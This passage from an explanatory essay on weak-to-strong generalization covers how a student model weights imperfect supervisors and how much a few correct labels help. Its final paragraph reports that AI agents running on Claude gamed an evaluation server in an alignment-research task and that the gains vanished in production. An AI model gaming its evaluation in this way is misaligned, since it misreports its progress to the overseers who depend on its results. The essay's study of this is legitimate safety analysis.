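| Weight on supervisor 1 | Weight on supervisor 2 | Error in World 1 | Error in World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
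| 3/8 | 5/8 | 3 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 5/8 | 3/8 | 2 | 3 |

The best weights in one world are the worst of these three in the other, and the learner can't tell which world is real from any amount of unlabelled data. It needs outside information, as it does when an overseer's labels might all be reversed. Without that information, equal weights are the safest choice, because any other weights do worse than equal weights in one of the two worlds.

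The learner also can't tell whether training on a given supervisor is worthwhile. In World 1, supervisor 1 has an error of 3.25, but a student trained on it alone has a higher error of 4.25. In World 2, supervisor 1 has an error of 11.25, and its student has a lower error of 8.25.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) may seem to contradict this, because in its experiments the student typically learned to give the most weight to the best of several supervisors without being told which that was. But the student first trained only on examples where the supervisors agreed, which assumes that agreement is a sign of truth. That assumption fails if supervisors share a blind spot. The two supervisors in Li and Cai's example never agree, so the student would have no examples to start from.

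### What a few correct labels add

The example lacks only one number, the effect of u on the correct answer, which is +1/2 in World 1 and −1/2 in World 2. If supervisor 1 has weight w, the student's answer changes with u by 2w − 2(1 − w) = 4w − 2. The learner can therefore choose the weights in three steps:

1. Multiply each correct label by the value of u for that question.
2. Average the results. The effect of v cancels out over many questions, which leaves an estimate of the effect of u.
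3. Set w to (2 + estimate)/4, so that the student's answer depends on u by the estimated amount.

An estimate of 1/2 gives a weight of 5/8, and −1/2 gives 3/8. With n exact labels, the student's error is on average 1/n above the best possible. Four labels therefore do as well as equal weights, and a hundred come within 0.01 of the best weights. This method doesn't use the fact that only two worlds are possible, which would let the learner identify the actual world from one label.

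In general, the extra error from choosing weights this way is at most proportional to (number of supervisors − 1)/n. It doesn't grow with the size of the student, so a few dozen correct labels may be enough to weight a handful of supervisors for a very large model. Knowing something about how the supervisors learned can reduce the number of labels needed. But the labels have to cover the relevant questions, and a random sample may contain none from a rare topic on which the supervisors differ.

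A developer with correct labels could also train the student on them directly. In the example, that would work better with about two or more labels, because enough correct labels can get the student's error down to 1, while the best mixture of supervisors only gets it down to 2. Li and Cai show that weak supervisors are worth using when there are few correct labels relative to what the student has to learn, and when some mixture of the supervisors comes close to the truth.

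These results assume a *linear* learner, meaning that training on a mixture of two sets of labels gives the same mixture of the students trained on each set. This holds if developers freeze a pretrained network and fit only a final linear layer by least squares, but not for ordinary fine-tuning. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because Burns and colleagues saw similar trends when they trained only a final linear layer. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) suggests that such findings may partly explain why so much early theory studied linear models.

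All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data. In one, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when they were structured. The size of the difference for real supervisors is an open question, though the experiments with random and copyable errors suggest it can be substantial.

### Whether small models err like people

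The supervisors in these experiments make mistakes mainly because they lack ability. People do too, but they also favour confident or flattering answers, and a capable student could learn to predict those preferences. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be much better at imitating people than their students were at imitating small models, because future models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. The test that added the supervisor's verdict to each question made imitation extremely easy. Even the confidence loss recovered only about 5% of the gap there, compared with about 80% on the original tasks. The encouraging results may therefore depend on errors that are unusually hard to copy.

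Pretraining may also have inflated the results. The students' pretraining data probably included discussions of similar questions by people who knew the answers, whereas a system that surpasses people can't learn its most advanced skills from human writing. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this by testing image models pretrained without labels. A student trained by a supervisor with 56.6% accuracy reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels. It thus recovered about 42% of the gap, though the task was recognising objects in photographs, which people already do well.

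In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor also labels a fixed set of examples before the student starts training. The student therefore can't exploit the supervisor's weaknesses the way learners do in reinforcement learning. A student might recover most of the gap on fixed questions and still be a poor reward model once another system starts optimising against it. Burns and colleagues list this as a question for future work.

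More recent progress may not carry over to practice either. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent a week improving earlier methods for a student with 4 billion parameters and a supervisor with 0.5 billion, and recovered 23% of the gap. AI agents running on Claude then raised this to 97% in five days. The agents could submit attempts to a server that scored them using correct answers, which nobody would have for a task beyond human ability. Anthropic found that the agents gamed the evaluation in unexpected ways, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.
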